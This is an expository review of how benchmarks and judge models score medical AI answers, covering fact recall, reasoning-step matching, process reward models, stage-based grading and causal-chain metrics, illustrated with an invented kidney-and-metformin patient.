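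*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIE, a set of 508 questions about patients at Stanford. Each reference answer is linked to supporting facts from the patient's earlier notes, usually about five. A judge splits the model's answer into facts and compares them with the reference. The answers' recall ranged from 28% to 78% across models and search methods.

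Precision was lower, at 17% to 63%, but this measure penalizes any fact missing from the reference, even one that is in the patient's record. In a sample of answers to 50 questions, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the record. The models were wordy and left facts out, but they rarely made them up. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer about one patient with stomach pain was true but misleading, because it reported two past episodes of pancreatitis and omitted two later admissions at which the relevant enzyme was normal.

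Recall was also lower on multi-hop questions, by 12 points when models read the most recent notes and by 20 points when they searched the record step by step. This contrasts with the gain from active search in the pregnancy records, although Cahoon and colleagues gave their agent only a keyword search.

### What code can check

Code is better than a language model for checking values, units and dates. A program can extract every number from an answer, convert its unit and compare it with the record. For example, it will match a glucose of 8.2 mmol/L to one of about 148 mg/dL, and do so the same way every time. It can also treat "January 1, 2024" and "2024-01-01" as the same day, a rule that Wang and colleagues instead write into a judge's prompt.

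But it is hard to write code that identifies what a number describes. In an answer about the invented patient, "38" could be her filtration rate, her age or her temperature. She could also read that her kidneys "filter about 40% less than they did", which is correct but contains neither 62 nor 38. A judge can handle both cases, and it is also needed to decide whether the fact supports the advice. It makes sense for the judge to identify which node a phrase refers to, and for code to then compare the values.

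### The doctor who does not recite

A good doctor might tell the invented patient, "Stop the ibuprofen, halve your metformin, and we'll repeat the kidney test next week." The doctor has read the May result and acted on it without stating it. Under Wang and colleagues' multi-hop rules, this answer gets no credit for the kidney node because it contains neither the value nor the date. Human graders in their study accepted sound advice of this kind more often than the judge did.

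This is a good objection, especially to rules that the model under test has not been told about. For multi-hop questions, Wang and colleagues ask the model to list the facts it uses and show how it reached its conclusion, so an answer without these ignores an instruction. The state-update prompt does not include that instruction, so it is much harder to justify penalizing a correct answer that omits the facts and reasoning.

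Accepting implicit use, as Xiang and colleagues do, is more lenient towards the doctor but leaves more to the judge's discretion. Asking whether the same advice would suit another patient on the same drugs is one way to limit that discretion. Advice to halve the dose suggests a loss of kidney function, whereas advice to repeat a kidney test is standard for anyone who combines ibuprofen with metformin. The judge would still have to guess what the doctor knew.

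It is usually better to have the model write its advice and its evidence separately, so that the patient gets two short sentences and the judge gets a list of dated facts to check. The model may still have reached its advice in some other way and then added the list. A researcher can test this only by removing a fact from the patient's record and seeing whether the advice changes.

Doctors also differ over which facts belong in an answer. Cahoon and colleagues took 100 of their questions and generated other reasonable interpretations of each, with a reference answer for every interpretation. Physicians accepted at least one new interpretation for 87 of the 100. When the judge scored each model's answer against whichever reference it matched best, average recall rose by 12 points. Scoring against a single reference had therefore penalised some legitimate choices, but the models still left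 out relevant facts even when more references were allowed.

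## Scoring the intermediate reasoning steps

A model can cite all the right facts about a patient and still reason badly from them, so the judge also needs a way to score the steps between the facts and the conclusion. Most methods report either the share of an expert's reasoning steps that appear in the model's answer or the share of the model's own steps that are sound.

### Matching an expert's steps

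*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 questions that need several steps of reasoning. Two physicians independently wrote out the steps for each question, and a third settled disagreements. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides separately for each expert step whether the tested model's full rationale supports it.

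Score = (expert steps that the rationale supports) / (all expert steps)

The benchmark score is the average over all questions. The judge searches the whole rationale for each step, so a model isn't penalized for giving the steps in a different order or spreading one step over several sentences.

In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 62-year-old man who develops a fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia on an X-ray after a week in hospital. The question asks which microbe is the likely cause. The expert rationale has three steps:

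- The fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection.
- Pneumonia that begins after a week in hospital was probably acquired there.
- In such a patient, if he is not on a ventilator, the most common cause is *Staphylococcus aureus*.

Llama-3.3-70B covered the first two of the expert's three steps and then chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. Answer-only grading gives it zero, while the step score is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Partial credit seems fair, but the missing step decides the answer, and the formula gives it no extra weight. The model also called the patient's white cell count of 8,900 slightly elevated, although that is within the normal range. Because the score is a form of recall, a false statement lowers it only if it makes one of the expert's steps wrong.

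Zhou and colleagues tested twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier. MedGemma-27B covered the most expert steps, 77%, followed by HuatuoGPT-o1-70B with 74% and DeepSeek-R1 with 73%. Med42-70B covered the fewest, 48%. DeepSeek-R1 led on treatment, MedGemma on diagnosis and HuatuoGPT on pharmacology.

The models rank very differently by accuracy. OpenAI's o3 chose the correct option most often, 69% of the time, but was not among the top three for reasoning. HuatuoGPT was right on 49% of the questions and MedGemma on only 38%, even though MedGemma covered three quarters of the experts' steps. Some of the gap between reasoning and accuracy comes from cases like the pneumonia patient, where the model does well until the deciding step. Some models also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The researchers extracted final answers with pattern-matching code, so correct answers phrased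 unusually may have been marked wrong. Memorised questions can't explain MedGemma's low accuracy, because they would have raised it.

Matching works best when experts have written the steps and largely agree on the route. It is also quick. GPT-4o-mini took about 52 minutes for a job that took the experts about 62 hours. But the judge can give credit for an idea that the model being graded considered and then rejected, as it did for one of Qwen3-32B's answers. Small judges also give scores that are far too high. Three small Llama models gave a set of Llama-3.3-70B's rationales scores of 70% to 89%, whereas seven larger models gave the same set 52% to 55%.

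### Splitting the model's own text

MedR-Bench, the benchmark of 1,453 published cases in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, counts both the model's steps and the reference steps. Its researchers ask each model to set out its reasoning step by step. GPT-4o then puts each step into one of four classes:

- **Citation** only restates information from the case.
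- **Repetition** restates a conclusion the model has already reached.
- **Redundancy** has no bearing on the decision.
- **Reasoning** adds something new that helps reach the decision.

Only steps in the last class count as effective. For each of these, GPT-4o writes search terms, summarises the top three web pages and decides whether the step agrees with them. It also looks through the model's text for each reference step taken from the case report. The benchmark has three scores for reasoning:

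Efficiency = (effective steps) / (all the model's steps)

Factuality = (effective steps that are correct) / (effective steps)

Completeness = (reference steps found in the text) / (all reference steps)

Factuality behaves like precision because its denominator comes from what the model wrote. A model can raise its factuality score by writing less and keeping to safe statements. Completeness behaves like recall because its denominator comes from the reference, so writing more can raise the score.

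However, factuality is a looser test than precision measured against the patient's record, because GPT-4o checks each step against general medical knowledge. A true statement that doesn't apply to this patient can pass. If a step misquotes a test result, GPT-4o may class it as a citation and never check it.

The table gives the results for diagnosis when the models had all the patient's test results.

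| Model | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash Thinking | 96% | 98% | 83% | 87% |
| Qwen-QwQ | 71% | 84% | 80% | 85% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 93% | 97% | 75% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 95% | 75% | 84% |

Qwen-QwQ's long outputs gave it the worst efficiency and factuality but the second-best completeness, so ranking by completeness alone would place it above DeepSeek-R1.

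Completeness also depends on which text the judge reads. DeepSeek-R1 produces a long "thinking" text before its formal answer. When the judge read that text instead of the answer, completeness rose from 78% to 91%. OpenAI's o3-mini does not show its thinking text. If the same is true of o3, then o3 may have received less credit in MedThink-Bench as a result.

A model can score well on its reasoning steps and still propose a treatment plan that is judged incorrect. On the 496 treatment cases, the five models had factuality scores of 94% to 97% and completeness scores of 68% to 78%, but only 21% to 31% of their treatment plans were judged correct. Doctors can often defend more than one treatment, so some of the rejected plans may have been reasonable. Even so, a developer could not have predicted the low accuracy from the reasoning scores.

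An average over steps also hides where the reasoning first went wrong. In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade every sentence of four models' reasoning about medical images. They defined the first failure point as *k*/*K*, where *k* is the position of the first invalid sentence and *K* is the total number of sentences. The earlier this point came, the more often the final answer was wrong. Among wrong answers, an early first failure was also associated with a larger share of invalid sentences afterwards.

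Hard questions could produce both early errors and wrong answers, so this pattern alone does not show that one causes the other. But Jung and colleagues then trained models with heavier penalties for early invalid steps. Early failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4%, and one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, improved its average accuracy on five other sets of questions from 27% to 31%. Their definition of a valid sentence is lenient. A sentence passes if it agrees with the expert's reasoning or helps to reach the correct answer, even if it only names that answer.

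### How the split changes the score

Suppose a model tells the invented patient: "You started ibuprofen in March, your filtration rate had fallen from 62 to 38 by May, and the ibuprofen probably caused the fall. Metformin also damages the kidneys, so you should pause both drugs." The claim about metformin is false because the drug is not known to harm the kidneys.

A grader can treat each sentence as a step, or each claim.

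| Split | Steps | Class and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| By sentence | 1. Ibuprofen probably caused the fall from 62 to 38 | Reasoning, correct |
| | 2. Metformin damages the kidneys, so pause both drugs | Reasoning, wrong |
| By claim | 1. She started ibuprofen in March | Citation |
| | 2. Her rate had fallen from 62 to 38 by May | Citation |
| | 3. The ibuprofen probably caused the fall | Reasoning, correct |
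| | 4. Metformin damages the kidneys | Reasoning, wrong |
| | 5. She should pause both drugs | Reasoning, correct |

Splitting the answer by sentence gives two steps, both effective and one of them correct, so efficiency is 100% and factuality is 50%. Splitting the same answer by claim gives five steps, of which three are effective and two of those three are correct, so efficiency drops to 60% and factuality rises to 67%.

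Completeness stays the same however the grader divides the answer, because the answer still contains two of the four reference nodes, the ibuprofen and the kidney result. This is an advantage of searching the whole text for each reference step, as MedThink-Bench also does.

Splitting by claim makes the error easier to locate, but separates "pause both drugs" from the false reason the model gave for it. The advice then passes as a correct step because pausing metformin can be justified for other reasons. Splitting by sentence keeps the reason and the advice together, but one false clause can fail a whole sentence. Comparisons between models are fair only if the grader splits every model's reasoning the same way.

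### Grading without a reference

Getting the steps from experts is expensive. An alternative is to let the judge decide what the steps should be, which Zhou and colleagues tried on the same 500 questions. Their judge estimates how many steps a question requires and then how many of them the model's rationale covers.

Score = (steps the judge considers covered) / (steps the judge considers necessary)

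Without a reference, all twelve models scored between 82% and 91%. Med42-70B, which had covered 48% of the experts' steps, scored 82%. The order also changed, with Qwen3-32B first instead of MedGemma. The scores barely correlated with the experts' marks, whereas the correlation reached 0.87 with a reference.

The weakness of this score is its denominator, the number of steps the judge lists as necessary. If the judge's list and the model's rationale both omit the unchanged metformin dose, the model loses no points. A fluent rationale may also lead the judge to list only the steps that the rationale contains, which gives the model a full score.

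This method is still useful for faults that a reader can detect from the question and the answer alone, such as a contradiction, a wrong sum or an invented test result. For these, the judge can mark each step the model wrote as right or wrong, without estimating how many steps the ideal answer has.

### Trained step graders

A developer with millions of steps to mark can train a small model to do it. Researchers call this a process reward model, because its scores can also serve as rewards when they train other models. After each step, it gives the probability that the step is correct. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, take the lowest of these probabilities as the score for the whole chain:

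Chain score = min(*r₁*, *r₂*, …, *r_K*)

where *r₁* to *r_K* are the scores of the *K* steps. If a chain has step scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the average is 0.68 but the chain score is 0.20. The minimum suits multi-hop questions, where one bad step can undo the rest.

Training such a grader requires many labelled steps, and physicians cannot label them all. A common shortcut is to have a model continue the reasoning from a given step several times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. If 6 out of 8 continuations succeed, the step gets a label of 0.75. Yun and colleagues object that this undervalues sound early steps in difficult cases. For example, a model might correctly note that a patient's kidney filtration rate has dropped, but this step would get a label of 0 if every continuation reached the wrong answer by failing to connect the drop with her metformin.

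Yun and colleagues gave a large language model the question, the correct answer and relevant medical documents, and had it label each step as right or wrong. They used these labels to train a grader with 8 billion parameters, and the training data cost less than $20. The grader also receives medical documents when it marks new answers.

The main test of the grader used its scores to help other models choose among their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 69% of one set of exam questions correctly. A majority vote over many attempts raised this to 75%, and weighting the votes by the grader's scores raised it to 78%. The scores therefore add some information to the vote. But a grader can help pick the right answer without scoring every step correctly, so the gain is only indirect evidence that its step scores are accurate.

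Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, directly tested the marks given to reasoning steps. They collected 6,500 medical questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning, and had language models insert errors into a copy of every chain. The 14 kinds of error include changing a number, inventing a finding, deleting a necessary step and reversing cause and effect. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the results. One of the altered chains relies on a blood test result that does not appear in the case, yet still reaches the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma, a type of tumour.

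The main score is the average of two F1 values, where F1 is a single number that combines precision and recall:

PRMScore = ½ F1(wrong steps) + ½ F1(correct steps)

The second half is there because a grader can find nearly every error by condemning nearly everything, as QwQ-32B did.

| Grader | PRMScore | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 39% | 86% | 16% |
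| Meditron3-8B, prompted | 47% | 10% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on MedPRMBench | 87% | 76% | 95% |

Zheng and colleagues prompted 20 models, without further training, to mark reasoning steps. GPT-5.4 did best, with a PRMScore of 75%. The grader from Yun and colleagues scored 56%. It flagged 84% of the wrong steps but also many correct ones.

The 87% in the last row may overstate how well the grader would do on mistakes that models make naturally, because Zheng and colleagues trained it on errors made in the same way as the test errors. They also accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 questions whose corrections failed this vote. That probably made the test easier for models, because it removed many of the cases on which doctors and models disagree. Some steps are hard even for physicians to classify. When physicians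 independently marked the same steps as right or wrong, they agreed on 85% of them.

The trained grader caught 97.5% of the steps with an altered number but only 53% of the errors caused by a missing prerequisite. A deleted step leaves no text to mark, so the grader has to detect that the next step comes too soon. Adding more training examples of this error raised detection by about 7 points but also slightly increased false alarms. A judge with an expert's list has a much easier task because it can check for that particular step. Trained graders therefore suit large volumes of reasoning without a reference, but are a poor choice when omissions are the main danger.

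### Grading by stage

The methods so far treat all steps alike, whether they involve reading a laboratory report or choosing a drug. Med Evidence Bench, the subject of *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gives separate scores for its six stages of reasoning. Its hardest part has 365 cases built around real laboratory reports, for which physicians wrote 2,992 weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. For the first five stages:

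Stage score = (weight of the criteria met) / (weight of all criteria for that stage)

The judge's instructions cover three aspects of an answer. For calculations, the judge checks that the answer keeps the reported values and units, uses the right formula and compares the result with the right threshold. For evidence, it checks that the answer applies a current rule whose conditions fit the patient; naming a guideline is not enough. For recommendations, it checks that the proposed action is proportionate to the risk and the evidence.

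| Stage | Mean score of ten models |
|---|---|
| Identifying relevant findings | 77.0% |
| Calculating | 39.2% |
| Matching the case to published evidence | 16.5% |
| Applying that evidence | 36.6% |
| Recommending next steps | 16.0% |
| Avoiding critical errors | 95.5% |

A developer can learn more from this profile than from a single average. The models usually noticed the abnormal results but rarely recommended what the physicians had specified. Baichuan-M4 had the best score for matching evidence, 34%, and the worst for recommendations, 8%.

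The low score for matching evidence is partly due to the criteria, which require the answer to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the models were prompted only to interpret the case. Every model scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it, which suggests that models often used a rule without citing it. Longer answers also scored higher, by about 6 percentage points per 1,000 extra characters in an experiment with two of the models.

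An answer with any critical error gets an overall score of zero for that case, a safeguard that the stage scores lack. For example, an answer that changed the invented patient's filtration rate from 38 to 48 would get no overall credit, however good its other steps were.

In some fields, fixed rules can replace the judge at this level of detail. *Beyond Outcome Verification* applies them to risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers follow set criteria to decide how far to trust a medical study, so code can check each decision. Few bedside decisions come with such complete rules, so stage-based grading of patient cases still needs physicians to write the criteria.

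### When every step is present but the links are wrong

Suppose a model tells the invented patient: "You have felt sick since June. Nausea can cause dehydration, which lowers the filtration rate. That is why yours fell from 62 to 38 in May. You take 1,000 mg of metformin twice daily and started ibuprofen in March. Drink more water and keep taking both drugs."

The answer contains all four nodes with the correct values and dates, so its coverage is 100%. Its general medical claims are also true, since dehydration lowers the filtration rate, and a check against medical websites would find little wrong. But her filtration rate fell before the nausea began, so the nausea cannot have caused the drop. The advice leaves her on both the ibuprofen and the excessive dose of metformin.

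Step matching catches the mistake if one of the expert's steps reads "ibuprofen lowered her filtration rate", because the judge will not find that step in the answer and the score will drop. If the steps record only that she started ibuprofen and that her rate fell, the answer keeps full marks.

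## Scoring causal links and reaching a verdict

*MedMemoryBench* scores facts and causal links separately. The node coverage rate (NCR) is the share of reference nodes whose specific content appears in the answer. Causal relation correctness (CRC) is the share of expected links that the answer states correctly. The answer that blamed dehydration for the invented patient's kidney trouble got all the facts right but none of the causal links, so it scores 4 out of 4 on NCR and 0 out of 3 on CRC.

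Good coverage is weak evidence of a good answer in other fields too. In a 2025 test cited by Jiang and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues used experts' checklists to grade models' long expert-level answers in nine fields. The models covered more than two thirds of the checklist items on average, but the best model's overall F1 was only 33%, and coverage was weakly related to accuracy.

### How the multi-hop judge marks an answer

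The prompt from Wang and colleagues gives the judge the question, the reference answer with an explanation, the list of nodes, the number of hops and the answer under review. For each node, the judge checks three conditions:

- **Condition A:** the answer gives the node's specific value, time or event.
- **Condition B:** the causal mechanism in the answer exactly matches the reference.
- **Condition C:** the answer makes clear that the information comes from the patient's history.

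The judge then works out two ratios.

NCR = (nodes that satisfy Condition A) / (all nodes)

CRC = (links stated correctly) / (expected links)

A link that skips an intermediate node gets no credit. The third score, chain completeness (CC), measures how complete the chain is from the first node to the conclusion. The judge chooses from five levels, each with a description.

| CC | Nodes covered | Links |
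|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | All | Correct |
| 0.7 | At least 80% | Core links correct |
| 0.5 | At least 60% | Main links correct |
| 0.3 | Some | Gaps |
| 0.0 | No valid chain, or completely wrong direction | |

To count as correct, an answer needs an NCR above 0.75, a CRC of at least 0.75, a CC of at least 0.7 and a conclusion that agrees with the reference. The prompt is inconsistent about the NCR threshold, which it gives as "NCR > 0.75" but explains as "at least three-quarters", which would be ≥ 0.75.

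The prompt also lists faults that each make an answer incorrect, including reasoning from general medical knowledge, giving a mechanism inconsistent with the reference, and scoring below 0.5 on any of the three measures.

The judge returns its marks as JSON, a machine-readable text format. Each node has three true-or-false fields (mentioned, specific data matched, causal link correct) and a note. The output then lists the three scores, a rating of how well the answer used the patient's history, an "is_correct" field and a written reason.

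The judge fills in "is_correct" itself, and the format lets it report an NCR of 0.5 and still mark the answer correct. A program could catch that contradiction but could not work out the whole verdict from the other fields, because none records whether the conclusion matches. The prompt also describes a "partially correct" category, but the output has no field for it. Wang and colleagues score every answer 1 or 0, so a partially correct answer gets 0.

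### Four answers about the invented patient

Suppose four models all give the invented patient the same advice: stop the ibuprofen, halve the metformin and have your kidneys rechecked. Answer-only grading passes all four. Their explanations differ:

- **Generic:** "Metformin often causes nausea. It builds up when the kidneys are weak, and painkillers can weaken them."
- **Complete:** "You started ibuprofen in March, and it impaired your kidneys. Your filtration rate had fallen from 62 to 38 by May. Your kidneys now clear less metformin, so 1,000 mg twice daily is too much. The drug has built up and made you feel sick since June."
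- **Diabetes blamed:** the same as the complete answer, except that after mentioning the ibuprofen it attributes the fall in filtration to her diabetes.
- **Kidney result skipped:** "You started ibuprofen in March while taking 1,000 mg of metformin twice daily. The ibuprofen made the metformin build up, which has made you feel sick since June."

The marks below are hand calculations from the prompt's rules, not the output of a real judge.

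| Answer | NCR | CRC | CC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0.0 | Incorrect |
| Complete | 4/4 | 3/3 | 1.0 | Correct |
| Diabetes blamed | 4/4 | 2/3 | 0.5 | Incorrect |
| Kidney result skipped | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.3 | Incorrect |

The generic answer is medically sound and its advice would help her, but it fails because it could have been given to any patient taking the same two drugs.

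The answer that attributes the drop to diabetes is the hardest to mark. Diabetes damages the kidneys, usually over years, and may be why her filtration rate started at only 62, but it is a poor explanation for a sudden drop of more than a third. The answer's CC should be 0.5 or 0.7, depending on whether the ibuprofen link counts as "core", which the prompt does not define. The answer fails either way because its CRC is 67%.

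The last answer loses two links because it leaves out one node, the kidneys. Its claim that ibuprofen made the metformin build up is broadly true, but the prompt gives no credit for a link that skips that node. Without the kidney step, a doctor reading the answer would have no test result to check.

The three failing answers all score 0, but the models that produced them need different improvements. The model that gave a generic answer needs to use the record, the one that named diabetes as the cause needs to reason better about causes, and the last needs to find or state the kidney result.

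### What the thresholds demand

The prompt's percentages apply to chains of only three to five nodes, so they are less lenient than they look. The table is an independent calculation from the printed rules, not a result that Wang and colleagues report. It assumes a linear chain, where *n* nodes have *n* − 1 links. Leaving out an end node loses one link, and leaving out a middle node loses two.

| Chain | First or last node missing | Middle node missing | One link wrong |
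|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nodes, 2 links | NCR 67%, CRC 50%: fails | NCR 67%, CRC 0%: fails | CRC 50%: fails |
| 4 nodes, 3 links | NCR 75%, CRC 67%: fails | NCR 75%, CRC 33%: fails | CRC 67%: fails |
| 5 nodes, 4 links | NCR 80%, CRC 75%: can pass | NCR 80%, CRC 50%: fails | CRC 75%: can pass |

For a chain of three or four nodes, an answer must therefore include every node and get every link right to pass. A CC of 0.7 requires 80% of the nodes, and three out of four is only 75%. Only a four-node chain can have an NCR of exactly 0.75, and that answer fails the CC rule anyway, so the choice of NCR sign doesn't affect the verdict.

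An answer can omit either the first or the last node of a five-node chain and still meet all three thresholds. The first node is often the root cause. If the invented patient's chain had a fifth node at the end, such as weight loss in July, an answer could meet the thresholds without mentioning ibuprofen. It would fail only the requirement for a matching conclusion, because it couldn't tell her to stop taking a drug it never mentions.

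An answer with one wrong link in a five-node chain meets the CRC threshold exactly, but it fails if the judge considers that link "core" or decides that it makes the whole mechanism inconsistent with the reference.

A vague node lowers an answer's scores less than a missing one. Suppose an answer to a five-node question includes "ibuprofen has weakened your kidneys, so metformin is building up" but doesn't give the value of 38. The kidney node fails Condition A, so NCR is 80%, but a judge can still credit both of that node's links. The answer then has a CRC of 100% and can pass, whereas an answer that omitted the kidneys would fail.

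Under these rules, difficulty also doesn't increase steadily with length. A hypothetical model might state each node with a probability of 90%, independently, and get a link right whenever it has stated both of its nodes. If the judge is lenient about "core" links, this model would pass 73% of three-node questions, 66% of four-node questions and 72% of five-node questions. The five-node questions are easier than the four-node ones only because their thresholds allow a model to omit either the first or the last node. A benchmark that mixes lengths should therefore report results for each length separately.

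The JSON format also creates uncertainty because it has one "causal link correct" field per node, so a four-node chain has four fields for three links. A judge that counted these fields would give the answer that gives diabetes as the cause a CRC of 3 out of 4, or 75%, and its verdict would then depend on what "core" means. Giving each link its own entry, with its cause and effect written out, would fix this.

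### When another mechanism is also sound

Under the prompt, the judge must not accept "equivalent substitutions" for the mechanism in the reference, so a different explanation gets no credit even if it sounds reasonable.

This rule is well justified in *MedMemoryBench* because its writers decided the cause of each event. An explanation that is plausible for one patient can be wrong for another. A judge that accepted any reasonable mechanism would have to decide medical questions that the physicians had already settled, and it might accept a fluent but wrong explanation. The mechanism also affects what the patient does next. If she believes that diabetes harmed her kidneys, when the cause was ibuprofen, she may take ibuprofen again the next time her knee hurts.

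Requiring an exact match is hard to defend when two descriptions of the same cause differ only in detail. Suppose the reference reads "ibuprofen impairs her kidneys" and an answer reads "ibuprofen narrows the small blood vessels supplying the kidneys' filters." The answer describes the same link more precisely, but a judge instructed to require an exact match could reject it. The rule is even harder to defend for real records, where the cause is itself a matter of opinion.

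In a sample of 60 multi-hop answers, the judge rejected about a quarter of those that human graders accepted. Wang and colleagues don't attribute these rejections to the mechanism rule, so it is unknown how many, if any, the rule caused.

A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The judge could credit a link if the answer names the right cause and effect, in the right direction, and adds no false mechanism. The account of narrowed blood vessels would then pass, and the answer that gives diabetes as the cause would still fail because the cause is different.

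If the reference holds several chains because clinicians accept different causes, the judge should take NCR and CRC from the same chain, so that an answer can't get credit for combining half of one explanation with half of another. A short alternative chain is also too easy to match. "Ibuprofen irritated her stomach" has only two nodes, the ibuprofen and the nausea, so almost any answer that mentions both with their dates would score 100%. To prevent this, the writer can require certain facts, such as the kidney result, whichever chain the answer follows.

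No list of alternative mechanisms will be complete, so the judge can be allowed to flag an unlisted but possibly sound one for a physician instead of accepting or rejecting the link. The physician reviews only the flagged links and adds any valid ones to the reference, so that later answers using them also get credit. The developer then has to regrade the earlier answers, or models tested later will have an advantage.

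Another repair is to adapt the Script Concordance Test from medical education. In this test, which Jiang and colleagues describe, test-takers judge how new information changes the plausibility of a hypothesis, and their answers are compared with those of an expert panel. A grader could similarly give each causal link credit in proportion to the share of clinicians who accept it. This would suit the link from metformin to nausea, the least certain in the invented patient's chain, but a panel would have to judge every link.

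CRC gives the same credit for "metformin is probably making you sick" and "metformin is definitely making you sick", which is a problem when the link is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 1,200 clinical documents (Du et al., 2026) in which models preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time. The reference could mark each link as certain or probable, and the judge could check whether the answer overstates that certainty.

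### Chains and graphs

The invented patient's metformin built up because her kidneys were clearing less of it and, separately, because nobody had reduced the dose. Her falling filtration rate did not cause the dose to stay the same, so her case does not quite fit a single causal chain.

A graph can show both causes leading to the same effect. Its five nodes are the ibuprofen, the fall in filtration, the unchanged dose, the build-up of metformin and the nausea, joined by four arrows, two of which point to the build-up. Suppose an answer leaves out only the dose. Scored against the original four-node line, it misses a middle node and two links, so it fails with a CRC of 1 out of 3. Scored against the graph, it misses one node and one arrow, so its NCR is 80% and its CRC is 75%, and it can pass. Because the shape of the reference can change the verdict on the same answer, its author needs to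 settle that shape before choosing thresholds.

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a general form of such a graph. Each node holds a subquestion, an intermediate answer and the identifiers of the passages that support it. An arrow from one subquestion to another means that the second cannot be answered without the answer to the first. The arrows never form a loop, so an error in one step can spread only to the steps that depend on it.

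A grader can use this structure to avoid punishing one mistake several times. Exam markers often give credit for correct working after an early slip, and a grader could likewise check whether each later step follows from what the answer has already stated. The answer that blames diabetes would then lose marks once, for the cause it names, and get full credit for reasoning correctly from weak kidneys to excess metformin.

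Graphs can also represent the evidence for and against competing diagnoses. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, converted 750 written diagnoses by five language models into graphs. The models had worked on 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, under three different prompts. The graphs have five types of node:

- clinical features, such as symptoms and test results
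- diagnoses, with the model's stated confidence
- general descriptors, such as "acute-onset"
- features that distinguish one diagnosis from another
- cited evidence, such as a guideline

Seven types of arrow connect them. A finding can support a diagnosis, count against it, distinguish between two diagnoses or trigger a reconsideration. A diagnosis can then be promoted, demoted or left unchanged. In one example, a model first diagnosed a scarring lung disease with 60% confidence. Small nodules and swollen lymph nodes counted against that diagnosis, and the model switched to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, with 65% confidence.

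A linear reference chain cannot represent a rejected explanation. In the invented patient's case, a graph with the seven arrows could record the evidence against dehydration, but it could not express that ibuprofen lowered her filtration rate, because none of the arrows means "caused". To grade causal chains this way, a developer would have to add that arrow.

GPT-5.4 extracted the graphs, which averaged 47 nodes and 59 arrows. Patel, a physician, compared 30 of them with the original texts. Patel judged 98.4% of the arrows correct and found that the graphs included 94.8% of the important relationships. These results are encouraging, but Patel was the only checker and had also designed the method.

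Comparing whole graphs worked much less well. Patel gave each pair of graphs a similarity score from 0 to 1. Pairs from two models that had both reached the correct diagnosis averaged 0.488, and pairs where both were wrong averaged 0.484. The similarity measure may explain this better than Patel's view that graph structure captures something accuracy does not. Shared findings and diagnoses contributed only about 0.3% of the typical score, and most of the rest reflected the general form of the graphs. Even graphs with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466.

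The choice of extractor also mattered. When GPT-5.4 converted the same text twice, the two graphs had a similarity of 0.825, but when Claude Opus 4.7 did the second conversion, the similarity was 0.593. A judge that graded answers by their overall similarity to a reference graph would therefore measure form and differences between extractors more than medical content. Checking the arrows one at a time avoids much of this problem.

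### Partial credit, weights and caps

One reason to use an all-or-nothing verdict is that one wrong link can invalidate the rest of the chain. The verdict is also easy to explain, and a model can't raise its score by stating easy facts. But if a developer improved a model so that it gave the answer that skips the kidney result instead of the generic answer, its score would not change.

Partial credit shows the improvement. The simplest version counts the invented patient's four nodes and three links as seven equal items. A weighted version gives more credit for the items that matter most. Here, the kidney result and the link from ibuprofen to the kidneys each have a weight of 5, and the other five items each have a weight of 1.

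Weighted score = (weight of the items the answer gets right) / (weight of all items)

| Answer | All-or-nothing | Equal items | Weighted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes blamed | 0 | 86% | 67% |
| Kidney result skipped | 0 | 57% | 27% |

When all items have equal weight, the answer that names diabetes as the cause looks nearly perfect. Unequal weights correct some of that, but they depend on clinical judgement, so physicians should set them before anyone sees the models' answers.

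Jiang and colleagues describe evidence that weighting criteria can change the results of an evaluation. Ismail and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those with the highest weight, which covered essential safety steps. More than half of these critical criteria were not met by any model. There were only five scenarios, and the clinicians made them hard on purpose, so the exact percentages won't apply to ordinary cases. Even so, an unweighted average would have hidden the gap between the low-stakes and critical criteria.

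With weighted scoring, enough small successes can outweigh a dangerous failure. Suppose the model that names diabetes as the cause also tells the patient to keep taking ibuprofen. Its weighted score for the chain is still 67%. HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, gives some harmful statements negative weights. A penalty of 5 would reduce this answer's score to 33%, but the same penalty would barely change the score if the reference had many more items.

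A cap sets a maximum score whenever a specified failure occurs, whatever the answer gets right elsewhere. *The Confident Liar* (2026), which evaluates debates between AI models, uses the strictest kind of cap. Its judge scores three aspects of the reasoning from 1 to 3 points each and flags severe failures such as invented evidence.

*Q* = 0 if the judge raises the flag; otherwise *Q* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃

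Med Evidence Bench similarly gives a zero for critical errors. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping scores for omissions too, because leaving out a warning can hurt a patient as much as a false statement. Physicians might cap the score of any answer that leaves the invented patient on ibuprofen.

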